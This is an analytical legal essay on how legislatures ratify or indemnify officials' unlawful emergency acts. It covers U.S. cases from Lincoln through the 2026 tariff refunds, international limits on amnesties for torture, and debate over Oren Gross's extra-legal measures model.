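Lincoln went further than most leaders in his position by publicly reporting his main measures, sending Congress the proclamations and acknowledging that some of them might not be legal. He asked Congress for its approval, which it had the power to give. Senators argued over his conduct for nearly a month, during which the Union lost the first major battle of the war at Bull Run, about thirty miles from the capital. Even then, the Senate, which strongly favoured the war, would not declare that everything he had done was lawful.

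That refusal is the best evidence that Congress exercised some judgment. Most of the South's senators had left, and the Senate expelled ten of them on July 11. It approved the recruitment of up to half a million volunteers by 34 votes to 4. Some of the loudest critics were easy to discount, since Breckinridge soon joined the Confederate army and the Senate expelled both him and Polk. But Sherman and Trumbull were Republicans who wanted to win the war, and they still would not vote to declare an illegal act legal.

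But nothing followed from their refusal. By July the new regiments existed, and Congress could not have rejected them without weakening the Union's defences in the middle of a war. Lincoln had chosen the date of the session. There were reasons to wait, since Washington was in danger in April and several states had not yet elected their representatives, but the delay meant that most of the decisions had been carried out before Congress met. Lincoln's request that Congress ratify his actions on the army was sincere, but Congress could hardly refuse it.

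Congress was freer to refuse on habeas corpus, since the army could have released Merryman or handed him to the civil courts without losing the war. It handed him over that July, and he never stood trial. Suspending habeas corpus was also the measure Lincoln had not asked Congress to forgive. When Congress left it out of the August act, he did not treat the omission as a refusal, and he extended the suspension again that October and across the whole country a year later. Ratification can restrain an official only if Congress's silence counts against him, and Lincoln could treat that silence as leaving his own view of the law intact.

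By 1864 Lincoln no longer described even his clearest breaches as awaiting approval. In an April letter to Albert Hodges, a Kentucky newspaper editor, he explained why he had emancipated slaves and enlisted Black soldiers after promising not to interfere with slavery. He compared the Constitution to a limb and the nation to a life, and said that a limb may be amputated to save a life. Measures that were otherwise unconstitutional, he wrote, "might become lawful, by becoming indispensable" to preserving the Constitution by preserving the nation.

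In his 1861 message, Lincoln had admitted that necessity might not make his enlargement of the army legal, and had looked to Congress to do so. In the letter to Hodges, he argued that necessity by itself made the measure lawful, and he avowed that he had taken this ground "right or wrong." An official who believes that necessity has already made his act lawful has no reason to ask the legislature to forgive it. Lord Camden had defended the grain embargo of 1766 with nearly the same argument, which Parliament made his government give up.

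## What can a legislature make good afterwards, and what can it not?

American courts answer this question with a rule from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. If an agent makes a deal without permission, the person he claimed to represent may approve it later, and the deal then binds that person as if the agent had permission from the start. Congress can likewise approve a federal official's unauthorised act, provided it could have authorised the act beforehand. Justice Grier used the rule as a second argument in the *Prize Cases*, but the Supreme Court did not explain it fully until 1907, in a dispute about customs duties.

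### The Philippine duties

During the war with Spain in 1898, President William McKinley ordered the army to collect duties on goods entering the Philippines. He had that power while the islands were enemy territory under American occupation. Once the peace treaty took effect in April 1899, the islands belonged to the United States, and he needed authority from Congress to tax goods arriving from American ports. Officials kept collecting the duties without that authority until Congress approved a tariff in March 1902, and importers sued for refunds.

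Congress tried to stop the refunds in July 1902 with a loosely worded ratifying clause. In *Lincoln v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause covered only duties that officials had collected in accordance with McKinley's order, which excluded the duties on American goods after the treaty. The Court confirmed that ruling on May 28, 1906. About a month later, Congress passed a new clause that "legalized and ratified" all the duties as fully as if an earlier act had specifically authorised them.

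Heinszen & Company had a refund claim pending at the time. According to the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Heinszen & Company* (1907), the firm's lawyers argued that it had paid only because soldiers were holding its goods, and that Congress was now confiscating its money. The government replied that importers had already recovered the duties from their customers and had enjoyed the protection the duties paid for.

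The importers lost. Justice Edward White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, thought the rule from agency law too elementary to need argument. The firm argued that its right to a refund was property protected by the Fifth Amendment. White answered that Congress had acquired a right to ratify when the officers took the money, so the firm's claim had always been subject to that right, and filing a lawsuit did not change this. Congress was also not inventing a tax on old shipments, because the duty had existed when the goods arrived and the importers had paid it.

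White's last point is his strongest, since an importer who knew about the duty could allow for it in his prices. His argument about property is too broad. If every claim against an official who lacked authority is subject to Congress's right to ratify, nobody has a secure claim for any harm Congress could have authorised.

White did recognise one exception, for cases in which other people have acquired rights in the meantime. Suppose an agent sells a painting without permission, and the owner, unaware of this, sells the same painting to someone else. The owner cannot defeat the second buyer's claim by later approving the first sale.

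Congress can ratify something it had forbidden, as well as something it had merely failed to authorise. In *Rafferty v. Smith, Bell & Co.* (1921), officials in the Philippines had collected export taxes that an act of Congress prohibited, and the taxpayers had won judgments for repayment in the islands' highest court. Congress then ratified the taxes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the ratification defeated the judgments because they were still open to review.

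The U.S. Supreme Court paid more attention to fairness in *Swayne & Hoyt, Ltd. v. United States* (1937). A group of steamship companies charged shippers an extra $2 a ton unless they promised to use only the group's ships. The Secretary of Commerce ordered the companies to stop. They argued that he lacked the authority because the executive order transferring it to him from an independent board was invalid. The Court did not decide whether the executive order was valid. It held that Congress had since ratified the transfer by funding the department's work and passing a statute that described the board's functions as "now vested" in the department.

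Justice Harlan Stone distinguished a law that creates new liability for finished transactions from one that repairs a mistake in administration "without injustice". The companies had received the same hearing and judicial review that a valid transfer would have given them, so they lost only a technical objection. Someone whose house officials had burned down would have lost much more. Under Stone's test, a court therefore has reason to examine a law approving the burning more closely than one approving a reorganisation.

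Courts still use the rule. Syfert's *United States v. Heinszen & Co*, an index of later citations, lists a 2024 federal appeals decision that restated it in a dispute between the surveillance camera maker Hikvision and the Federal Communications Commission.

### How clearly must Congress speak?

Courts examined what Congress had approved most closely in cases arising from the detention of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. On February 19, 1942, President Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from designated areas and restrict those who remained. On March 21 Congress made it a crime to disobey such restrictions. Three days later the general in command on the West Coast imposed a night curfew on everyone of Japanese ancestry there. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student born in Seattle, deliberately broke the curfew.

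The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943) held that the March act had ratified the executive order. The act did not use the word "ratify", but there was strong evidence that Congress meant to do so. The Secretary of War had requested the law to enforce the President's order, and both committees' reports had printed the order and mentioned curfews. The Court added that Congress had authorised the curfew only "so far as it lawfully could". Ratification established that the general had acted with Congress's support. The Court still had to decide whether Congress and the President together could impose a curfew on citizens because of their ancestry, and it decided that they could.

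The U.S. government admitted that Mitsuye Endo was a loyal citizen but held her in a camp under rules that restricted where released prisoners could live and work. It argued that Congress had ratified those rules by funding the agency that ran the camps. In *Ex parte Endo*, decided in December 1944, the Supreme Court accepted that an appropriation could ratify executive action, but only if it "plainly" showed an intention to grant "the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had voted a lump sum for the whole programme and set nothing aside for detaining loyal citizens. The Court ordered Endo's release.

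Justice Owen Roberts agreed that she should go free but called this reasoning evasive. Congress had received detailed reports and testimony about the camps before it voted the money. He thought that Congress had plainly approved the detention and that the Court should have said it was unconstitutional. He was probably right about what Congress knew, but he overlooked a merit of the majority's rule, which stops a government from treating a vote to feed and house prisoners as approval of their imprisonment.

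Courts have been less demanding when liberty was not at stake. In *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court treated appropriations as confirming the President's power to merge wartime agencies. The clause Congress put into the soldiers' pay act of 1861 would probably pass that test for the new regiments it funded, but it would fail *Endo*'s test for the arrests in Maryland because it did not mention them.

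Even a clear ratification may rest on false information. In 1942 Congress ratified the policy of excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States*. In 1983 a federal court in California voided Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government's chief advocate had suppressed a naval intelligence report that contradicted the claims of spying. Congress repudiated the policy in 1988 by giving reparations to the surviving detainees.

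### Does silence count?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because a strike was about to begin. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote again, acknowledging that Congress could reject what he had done, but Congress neither approved nor rejected the seizure.

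The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government. Justice Hugo Black held that Truman had made law, which only Congress could do, and gave no weight to Congress's silence. Others in the majority emphasised that in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories and decided against it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought Truman had acted properly by keeping steel production going until Congress could choose a policy.

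Truman's conduct resembled what the early American doctrine required in one respect, since he reported to Congress immediately and invited it to decide. But he maintained that he had the power to seize the mills, so he was not asking Congress to forgive a breach. He also could not claim that Congress was out of reach, because it was in session and could have passed a law within days.

Justice Robert Jackson, whose separate opinion later courts have followed more than Black's, placed presidential acts in three groups, according to whether Congress had authorised them, said nothing, or opposed them. Where Congress had said nothing, he wrote, its "inertia, indifference or quiescence" might in practice invite the President to act. He put the steel seizure among the acts Congress had opposed.

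The Court accepted Congress's acquiescence in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan then suspended the suits. An engineering company that an Iranian agency owed over $3 million argued that no statute gave him the power to do this. Justice William Rehnquist agreed that no statute did so expressly, but upheld the suspension because Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century and Congress had repeatedly legislated on the assumption that they could. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement without objecting.

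The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Truman relied on eight weeks of silence about a single seizure, whereas Reagan could point to a long practice that Congress had known about and supported with legislation. That kind of history is evidence that the President already had the power and so did not break the law, but it does not excuse him if he did.

Treating a short silence as approval would also shift the burden of winning a vote from the official to his opponents. An official who needs ratification has to persuade a majority in both houses. If silence were enough, his opponents would have to pass a law against him, and they would need two-thirds of each house if the President vetoed it. The Court has since discouraged broad readings of Rehnquist's opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the justices called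 that case "exceedingly narrow" this February and refused to apply it to tariffs.

### What ratification cannot repair

Congress cannot ratify an act that the Constitution barred it from authorising. It could not have made Lambdin Milligan's military trial lawful by approving it afterwards, because it had no power to subject him to one while Indiana's civil courts were open. The 1863 act still limited his damages. Constitutional rights therefore restrict a legislature's power to validate unlawful acts more than its power to indemnify the officials responsible.

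Congress also cannot use ratification to punish people retroactively. If someone disobeys an order that has no legal force, Congress cannot make the disobedience a crime by approving the order later. Hirabayashi could not raise this objection because he broke the curfew in May, after Congress had passed its act.

Timing can matter in civil cases too. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a person who ratifies an act must still have the power to do it at that time. The commission had filed an appeal without the required permission from the Solicitor General. He gave it after the deadline, when he could no longer have filed the appeal himself, so his permission came too late.

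Congress may approve an unauthorised seizure of land for public use, but the Fifth Amendment still requires it to pay the owner. Congress also cannot order a court to reopen a final judgment that nobody can appeal, as the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995). A government that wants to cancel its debts by ratification therefore has to act before the last appeal is over. The taxpayers in *Rafferty* lost because their judgments were not yet final.

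A victim's claim to a remedy is weaker than a right to property, at least in American federal law, because the Constitution contains no general guarantee of damages for official wrongs. Even after a victim wins in court, the legislature may still decide how much to pay. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes an English example. Bankers who had lent money to Charles II sued the Crown for the interest it had stopped paying, and the House of Lords eventually ruled for them. But Parliament, which controlled the revenue, gave them three per cent a year instead of the promised six, and provided that paying half the capital would settle the debt. The bankers still did better than before they sued, when Parliament had rejected their petitions.

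### Torture and amnesties for killing

International law restricts forgiveness more tightly when officials have tortured or murdered people. Under the United Nations Convention against Torture, no war, other emergency or order from a superior can justify torture. States that have joined must criminalise it, refer suspects for prosecution or extradite them, and ensure victims can obtain compensation. A legislature could meet the last duty by compensating victims from public funds instead of making the officer pay. But it would breach the other duties if it gave the officer complete immunity from prosecution, even if he had tortured a prisoner to find a bomb.

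The leading decision on amnesties concerned killings in Peru. In November 1991 a death squad of soldiers killed fifteen people at a party in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima. When a judge investigated in 1995, Peru's Congress passed an amnesty for members of the security forces. The judge refused to apply it, and Congress quickly passed a second law that forbade judges to review the first. The Irish Parliament had reacted in much the same way to Bernard Wright's verdict against Thomas Fitzgerald in 1799, but the Peruvian victims could go to a court outside the country. In *Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the two laws had no legal effect, because states may not use amnesties to prevent the investigation and punishment of torture, unlawful executions and forced disappearances. Peruvian courts later convicted former President Alberto Fujimori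 over the killings.

The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious in *Marguš v. Croatia* (2014). Fred Marguš, a Croatian army commander, was charged with murdering civilians in 1991. A court dropped the case under a general amnesty, but prosecutors charged him again and he went to prison for war crimes. He complained that the state had tried him twice for the same offence. The judges rejected the complaint and noted a growing tendency in international law to regard amnesties for grave human rights abuses as unacceptable. They left open whether such an amnesty could be valid if it formed part of a reconciliation process or came with compensation for the victims, but Marguš's amnesty met neither condition.

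Neither ruling would stop a parliament from granting an ordinary indemnity, such as one for an illegal grain embargo, an unauthorised purchase of weapons or a search without a warrant. Both rulings also depend on governments to obey them. In August 2025 Peru enacted another amnesty for soldiers and police accused of abuses between 1980 and 2000, despite objections from the Inter-American Court. But an official who relies on such a law has reason to be careful about travelling, because a country that prosecutes torturers under the Convention has no duty to honour a foreign pardon or amnesty. In *Phillips v Eyre*, by contrast, a colonial indemnity defeated a lawsuit in England.

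### Constitutions that mention indemnity

Some constitutions provide for indemnity expressly. Article 34 of the Indian constitution allows Parliament to indemnify officials, or anyone else, for acts connected with maintaining or restoring order in an area where martial law was in force. Parliament may also validate sentences, punishments and forfeitures imposed under martial law. The article overrides the fundamental rights that precede it in the same part of the constitution, so Parliament can forgive some acts that those rights would have barred it from authorising. It contains no good-faith clause and does not mention compensation. Its main limit is that martial law must have been in force, which excludes most emergencies.

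Under section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, no law that Parliament passes to authorise or deal with a state of emergency may indemnify the state or any person for an unlawful act. The drafters had seen apartheid governments use emergency regulations to protect the police from lawsuits. Fiji, by contrast, has entrenched immunities for those who took part in its coups.

### Why American officials seldom need to ask

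Few federal officers now face a personal damages judgment like the one that led Captain Little to ask Congress for relief. Since 1988, when someone sues a federal employee for an ordinary wrong committed on the job, such as trespass, the United States usually takes the employee's place as defendant. The Supreme Court has also made it very difficult to sue federal officers for damages for violating the Constitution.

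In the suits that remain, most of them against state and local officials, defendants can still claim qualified immunity. Until 1982 courts often asked whether an officer had acted maliciously. Now they ask whether a reasonable officer would have known that the conduct was unlawful, and usually look for an earlier case to settle it. Because the test no longer depends on what the officer was thinking, an official who deliberately breaks the law in an emergency may be immune if no court had clearly said the act was illegal, and such rulings are hardest to find when the emergency is unprecedented. This is so even though the doctrine is usually summarized as protecting everyone except the incompetent and "those who knowingly violate the law", a phrase that seems to describe such an official.

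*Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* argues that qualified immunity can also make it harder for victims to seek compensation from the legislature. Congress can still compensate people individually, as it did in 1994 for a woman assaulted by a federal official. But since 2009 courts have been able to dismiss a case because the law was unclear, without deciding whether the officer broke it. The victim then has no finding of illegality to take to the legislature, and may never obtain the documents and testimony that would support a petition. The note concedes that trial judges resist early dismissal. In a study by the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz, they granted qualified immunity at the first stage in under one per cent of cases.

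When plaintiffs do win, the government nearly always pays. In another study, from 2014, Schwartz found that police officers personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. Governments cover the rest without a petition or debate, and usually without considering whether the officer deserved indemnity.

Criminal liability is the larger remaining risk, and presidents can remove much of it. A president can pardon someone before trial, though not before the offence, and Congress has no say. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former Secretary of Defense, who was about to stand trial on charges that included lying to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair. In that affair, officials had secretly sold arms to Iran, used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua, and deceived Congress. Bush, who had been Vice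 President during the affair, praised the patriotism of Weinberger and five others he pardoned.

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using the core powers the Constitution gives the office, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. He has none for private conduct. Courts may not examine his motives when deciding whether an act was official, so they cannot ask at that stage whether he honestly believed there was an emergency. Presidents were already immune from lawsuits for damages over their official acts. A President who exceeds his powers now takes little legal risk, and can pardon the subordinates who help him.

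Protected officials still face some risks. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, and Congress can impeach a President who is immune from prosecution. More importantly, protecting an official does not make the act lawful. Truman was in no danger of having to pay personally for seizing the steel mills, but he still had to return them.

### The emergency tariffs

The same distinction explains why a government might still want ratification when none of its officials needs it. In 2025 President Donald Trump used a 1977 emergency statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the statute did not authorise tariffs. The government had collected money without legal authority, as it had in the Philippines, but on a much larger scale. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that the government might have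 to refund billions of dollars to importers who had already passed the cost on to their customers. The government's lawyers had made the same complaint about Heinszen.

A month before the decision, the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Potential Refunds of Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) that Congress could consider expressly approving the tariffs to prevent some or all refunds. The Philippine case would strongly support such a law, since Congress has the power to tax imports, but it would not answer every objection. The importers in 1907 had argued that Congress could not ratify the duties because it could not have delegated its tariff power to the President. White relied on Congress's special authority over the Philippines to answer them, which would not help a government defending tariffs at American ports.

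The legislation that followed the ruling dealt with other matters. Three days after the ruling, Democratic senators introduced a bill to require repayment, according to Chain Store Age's *Democrats introduce tariff refund bills; Trump says he can issue levies*. In September 2026, Congress approved a Russia sanctions bill that allows additional duties. DeLuca (2026), in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, argued that Congress would share responsibility for any resulting tariffs. Under the test in Endo's case, a new power to impose future duties would not ratify the old ones.

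Refunds have meanwhile gone forward in the courts. In March a judge of the Court of International Trade ordered customs officials to recalculate what importers owed without the unlawful duties, as ASU College of Law's *Trump seeks alternatives after Supreme Court tariff ruling* reports. In November lawyers for a class of importers asked for an order to refund everyone eligible automatically. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the total at $166 billion. In 1900 an importer seeking a refund had sued the collector of the port of New York by name. The Treasury will pay the 2026 refunds, and the officials who imposed and collected the tariffs will owe nothing.

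## How is the extra-legal measures model meant to restrain officials, and does it survive its critics?

The extra-legal measures model works only if officials have something to lose when they break the law. Gross published it in early 2003, while Americans argued over military tribunals for suspected terrorists and the government prepared for a possible war in Iraq. He thought governments usually overreact to violent crises, and that having to break the law openly would restrain officials better than emergency statutes had.

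### Why prefer lawbreaking to an emergency law?

Gross assumes that grave emergencies call for extraordinary action. He also assumes that constitutional arguments have never greatly constrained a government facing such an emergency, so a strict prohibition would not stop it. His third assumption is that emergency measures will probably become part of ordinary law, which means that writing an exception into the law would do lasting damage. He therefore proposes leaving the law as it is and having officials break it openly in extreme cases.

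For the second premise he cites Francis Biddle, Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, who wrote that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President". For the third he gives several examples. In one, from 1988, British ministers restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland as the Irish Republican Army stepped up its attacks. They said terrorists trained to say nothing were defeating interrogators, but their order applied to every criminal suspect there. Six years later Parliament adopted almost identical provisions for England and Wales, and people who had accepted the change in Northern Ireland found it hard to oppose at home.

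Israel inherited emergency regulations that the British had imposed on Palestine in 1945. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical in 1951, but when he became prime minister his government said the state could not do without special measures. Israeli ministers had a separate power to issue emergency regulations. They used it sparingly, mostly for security, until the war of 1973, and afterwards almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary policy.

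These examples show that emergency powers can spread, but Gross's argument depends on the stronger claim that they usually do. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who defend broad executive power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), deny any such general tendency. The tariffs of 2025 support both sides, since a president stretched an emergency statute to impose them and the Supreme Court then stopped him.

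A legislature might also design emergency powers that are hard to prolong. In *The Constitution of Law*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, the model's most persistent critic, describes a proposal of this kind by the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman. The legislature would have to approve a state of emergency soon after it began and renew it at short intervals, each time by a larger majority, so that eventually a small minority could end it. Gross doubted that expiry dates would make much difference. But if a scheme like Ackerman's did work, Gross's third premise would no longer be a reason to prefer illegality.

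### The bomb in the shopping mall

Gross illustrates the model with a hypothetical case. The police are certain that a woman in their custody has planted a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. It may go off at any moment and kill thousands of people, and there may be no time to evacuate. The police are equally certain that torture is the only way to make her reveal where it is. Gross assumes that they will torture her.

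Gross expects the police to deny the torture afterwards, to say that what they did fell short of torture, or to argue that necessity made it lawful. They might instead ask a judge beforehand for a "torture warrant". A denial conceals the act. The legal arguments and the warrant would make torture something the law sometimes allows, and Gross thinks this would corrupt the law.

Under his model the ban on torture remains absolute. The officers must first answer the obvious question of what to do, and in this example the answer is to torture the prisoner and find the bomb. They must also answer the tragic question of whether any choice is free from serious wrong. None is, because torture violates a fundamental principle even when it saves thousands of lives. Making the right practical choice therefore does not clear them. They must openly admit what they did and let the public decide what should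 happen to them.

The public might demand the resignation of officers who tortured a prisoner, or leave them to face prosecution and a lawsuit. Or the legislature might pass a statute to protect them. If a president had authorised the torture, voters might re-elect him after a campaign in which it was a major issue. Gross adds that ratification need not prevent the prisoner from obtaining compensation, and that the officers could still face proceedings in other countries.

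The example is easier than a real case because the police know everything they need to know. Real officers might have the wrong woman, or get a false answer from the right one. Gross acknowledges that every element of the story is open to challenge and expects these doubts to come out when the public debates ratification. That would help the public judge the officers, but it would come too late to protect an innocent prisoner. The example also fits his model badly because the Convention against Torture would not let a legislature give the officers complete immunity.

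Posner and Vermeule attacked this treatment of torture in *Should Coercive Interrogation Be Legal?* (2006). They called it "outlaw and forgive" and argued that if coercive interrogation is ever justified, the law should permit it under strict regulation. The law already treats police shootings this way, allowing them in defined circumstances without requiring each officer to confess to a crime. Gross answers that legal torture would spread, as other emergency powers have. The way regulated practices work supports his answer, since they need trained staff, approved methods and supervisors, all of which make the next use easier. But Posner and Vermeule's objection remains a real difficulty, because once officials can foresee a kind of emergency well enough to plan for it, they have no good reason to leave the decision to whichever officer is willing to risk prison.

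### What is supposed to make officials hesitate?

Some of the model's restraints apply before an official acts. Gross expects officials to feel uneasy about breaking the law even for the public's benefit, especially in a country whose constitution is old and cherished. An emergency statute removes that unease, because an official who relies on it is acting lawfully.

Officials must then admit what they did and that it was illegal. Gross thinks this will keep the public alert to any seizure of power and prevent citizens from claiming later that they did not know. Officials must also give reasons, explaining both that the bomb was about to explode and why it was acceptable to wrong the prisoner. An official who expects to have to explain this may choose a milder measure. Foreign governments and international courts may also ask for reasons.

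The public may reject an official's act even when the official had good reasons for it. People might disagree about how serious the danger was, consider the violated principle too important, or make a mistake. Gross expects approval to be least certain when the official has violated the most important rights. If the public rejects the act, the official may have to pay damages or stand trial.

The same is true if the public never decides. This is Gross's greatest departure from Locke, who thought the people's silence could count as acquiescence. Gross follows Jefferson in requiring explicit approval of the particular act. That rule would have prevented Lincoln from treating Congress's silence on habeas corpus as permission to continue. But officials do not need approval to escape liability if nobody can sue them and no prosecutor will charge them. In the United States, immunity now blocks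 many of the lawsuits that Gross's model depends on, so a country that adopted the model would have to restore some of the personal liability that Captain Little faced.

A burden this heavy might also stop officials from acting when they should. Gross seems untroubled by that. His later chapter, *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009), opens with an epigraph on whether the burden would be so great that only perfectly extraordinary circumstances would induce anyone to act. The epigraph's answer is "of course yes, that's the point". But the burden may fall unevenly, making a scrupulous officer hesitate too long without deterring a reckless one who is sure of being a hero.

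The last restraint concerns later emergencies. When a court upholds an emergency measure, it creates a precedent that other governments can use. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in his dissent in *Korematsu*, the case on the exclusion of Japanese Americans. He thought an unconstitutional military order was unlikely to outlast the emergency, but a judgment approving it left behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". Gross agrees, and adds that his model would free judges to protect rights more fully. They would not have to write exceptions into a right for fear of a future disaster, because officials could always break the law if one came. In *Defending Korematsu?* (2003), the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet similarly suggested that emergency action might be better outside the Constitution, where everyone can see that it is extraordinary, than inside it, where it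 comes to seem normal.

However, an act can become a precedent without a court ruling. British ministers in 1818 relied on the indemnity of 1801, and Lincoln cited the refund of Andrew Jackson's fine to defend arrests made by his own administration. Gross accepts that extralegal acts may set political precedents and that ratification may eventually change the law, though he insists that the law could change this way only with the public's informed participation. His model therefore protects much less against bad political precedents than against bad judicial ones.

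Gross's account of these restraints seems to conflict with his second premise. If constitutional law has hardly constrained governments in emergencies, it is unclear why knowing that they are acting illegally would make officials hesitate. Gross answers in part that illegality makes acting riskier for officials, which will deter them in lesser crises but not in extreme ones. He could also point out that presidents have seldom had to admit to acting illegally. Biddle was writing about Roosevelt's order against Japanese Americans, which Congress and the Supreme Court both supported. Roosevelt never had to defend the order as a crime, so the case does not show whether having to do so would have stopped him.

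### Would officials confess?

The model does not compel officials to be honest. If necessity can override the law against torture, it can also override the duty to disclose the torture, and an official can usually find a national security reason to keep quiet. Gross acknowledges this objection in a footnote but never answers it directly.

His own example makes the problem worse, because he predicts that under the existing approaches the police would deny the torture or insist it was legal, yet his model requires the same police to confess. The possibility of ratification gives them some reason to confess, but doing so exposes them to prison if the public is unforgiving, while concealment may protect them completely. Even the leaders who came closest to the model did not confess everything. Jefferson made his admission about Louisiana in private letters, and Lincoln waited more than a year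 to tell Congress about the $2 million he had advanced.

This objection narrows the model considerably. It still fits acts that the government cannot hide, such as embargoing grain, enlarging the army or seizing a steel mill, because an official gives up little by confessing to what everyone already knows. After a secret interrogation, however, the prisoner may be the only witness willing to talk. For acts of that kind, the model depends on investigators, a free press and penalties for concealment, and Gross's confession would come last, after others had found out most of the truth.

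### If forgiveness is predictable, has the law already changed?

Dyzenhaus argues that if officials adopted the model as a guide, they would rightly come to expect an act of indemnity. Parliament's forgiveness would then work much like a power granted in advance, as Dicey had already noticed. Gross had answered a version of this point in 2003, writing that even an official with a very good chance of ratification must fear that it will not come and must consider the wider harm to the country.

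This disagreement is about how legislatures and officials behave. Gross relies most on uncertainty about forgiveness to restrain officials, but it will restrain nobody if legislatures nearly always forgive and officials know it. Dyzenhaus's prediction fails, however, if legislatures refuse often enough to worry a cautious official.

Dyzenhaus also objects to the model in principle. He argues that by inviting officials to act outside the law, Gross accepts that emergencies are "legal black holes", situations in which no law controls the government, but then brings the law back afterwards to punish or protect those officials. Dyzenhaus takes this as a sign that Gross cannot hold to his own position.

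The charge that the model creates a black hole, where the prisoner would have no law to invoke, is unfair to the original version. The law against torture applies to the officers while they are torturing her, and she can invoke it against them the next day. Gross needs the law to stay in force, because otherwise the officers would have nothing to confess. *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* addresses the charge, starting from the premise that officials must obey the law like everybody else and may consider breaking it only in an extreme case. The charge becomes fair once a legislature passes a sweeping indemnity that cancels the victims' claims without examining them, as Parliament did in 1818.

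Gross once moved towards a weaker position. According to Dyzenhaus, he suggested in a 2005 essay that the power to act outside the law might itself belong to the constitution. He immediately saw the danger that someone with such a power could also break any limits on it. The idea would also undo his model, because an official who used the power properly would have nothing to admit.

Dyzenhaus prefers that legislatures, governments and judges share the work of keeping emergency action within the law. In the introduction to his book, he defines the rule of law as a set of fundamental principles that protect people from arbitrary power, whether or not a constitution lists them, so a statute permitting the action is not enough. Where ordinary courts are poorly suited to a problem, he would create new institutions, such as the British tribunal with expertise in security and immigration that reviewed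 the detention of foreign terrorism suspects after 2001, although he thinks those suspects still faced indefinite detention without charge. He is especially critical of "grey holes", in which prisoners have some procedures but not enough to contest their detention, because these let a government claim that it is respecting the law. Like Gross, he would rather see an abuse committed openly than disguised as lawful.

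The weakness of this alternative is that it relies on judges, and Dyzenhaus acknowledges that they have failed in the past. He describes the case of Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom South African police were holding for interrogation in the early 1960s. Two judges ruled that denying him anything to read would punish a man whom no court had convicted. The country's highest court reversed them because the statute was meant to put psychological pressure on prisoners to talk. In Dyzenhaus's view, that decision encouraged the security forces to believe that they could torture prisoners with impunity. He answers that dissenting judges in such cases have shown what the law could have done. That is true, but the dissents did not help the prisoners who lost.

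Dyzenhaus also limits his argument to how to legislate for emergencies when there is time to think. He says he is not asking how officials should react when no legislation covers an emergency, so he and Gross are partly answering different questions. Dyzenhaus has the better answer for emergencies that a legislature can foresee. Posner and Vermeule agree with him about legislating in advance, although they would give the executive far more freedom. Gross's model is most useful when the danger is new, the statute doesn't cover it or forbids the only remedy, and nobody can change the statute in time.

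### Who protects the people a majority dislikes?

The public that judges the official may not include many of the people he harmed. Gross cites the legal scholar Henry Monaghan's warning that the political process will almost always support a popular president who sacrifices an unpopular minority. Gross also admits that his model contains no limit on what the public may ratify, so the public could approve an act that destroyed the constitution.

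He considers adding limits, such as placing certain fundamental rights beyond the public's power or giving special protection to minorities. He is reluctant because these limits would take away part of the decision that his theory leaves to the people. He falls back on the American judge Learned Hand's remark that liberty lies in people's hearts and that no constitution or court can save it once it dies there.

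Hand's remark does not answer the objection, because it assumes that people who give up liberty are giving up their own. The members of Congress who ratified the exclusion of Japanese Americans in 1942 did not have to leave their own homes. The Jamaican legislature that forgave Governor Eyre represented very few of the people his forces had flogged. Gross uses his example from Northern Ireland to show how readily people accept harsh measures when someone else bears them, yet he would ask those same people to decide whether an official went too far. He may also be wrong that approval is least certain for the gravest violations, since people who fear or despise the victims may not regard the violations as grave.

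This objection defeats the model in the form Gross gave it in 2003, in which public approval alone could settle the matter. The model can survive if there are limits on what a majority may forgive, though the public would then no longer have the final decision in every case. International law already sets some of these limits for torture and unlawful killing.

McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, raises a related objection on behalf of victims. In Gross's account, an election, a statute or a prosecutor's decision can each count as ratification, and one can correct another. McCardle points out that no rule determines which is final. He imagines a victim who wins damages in court, but then the press turns against the verdict and the legislature passes an indemnity. Even if she keeps the money, she loses the judgment's authoritative public statement that the state had wronged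 her.

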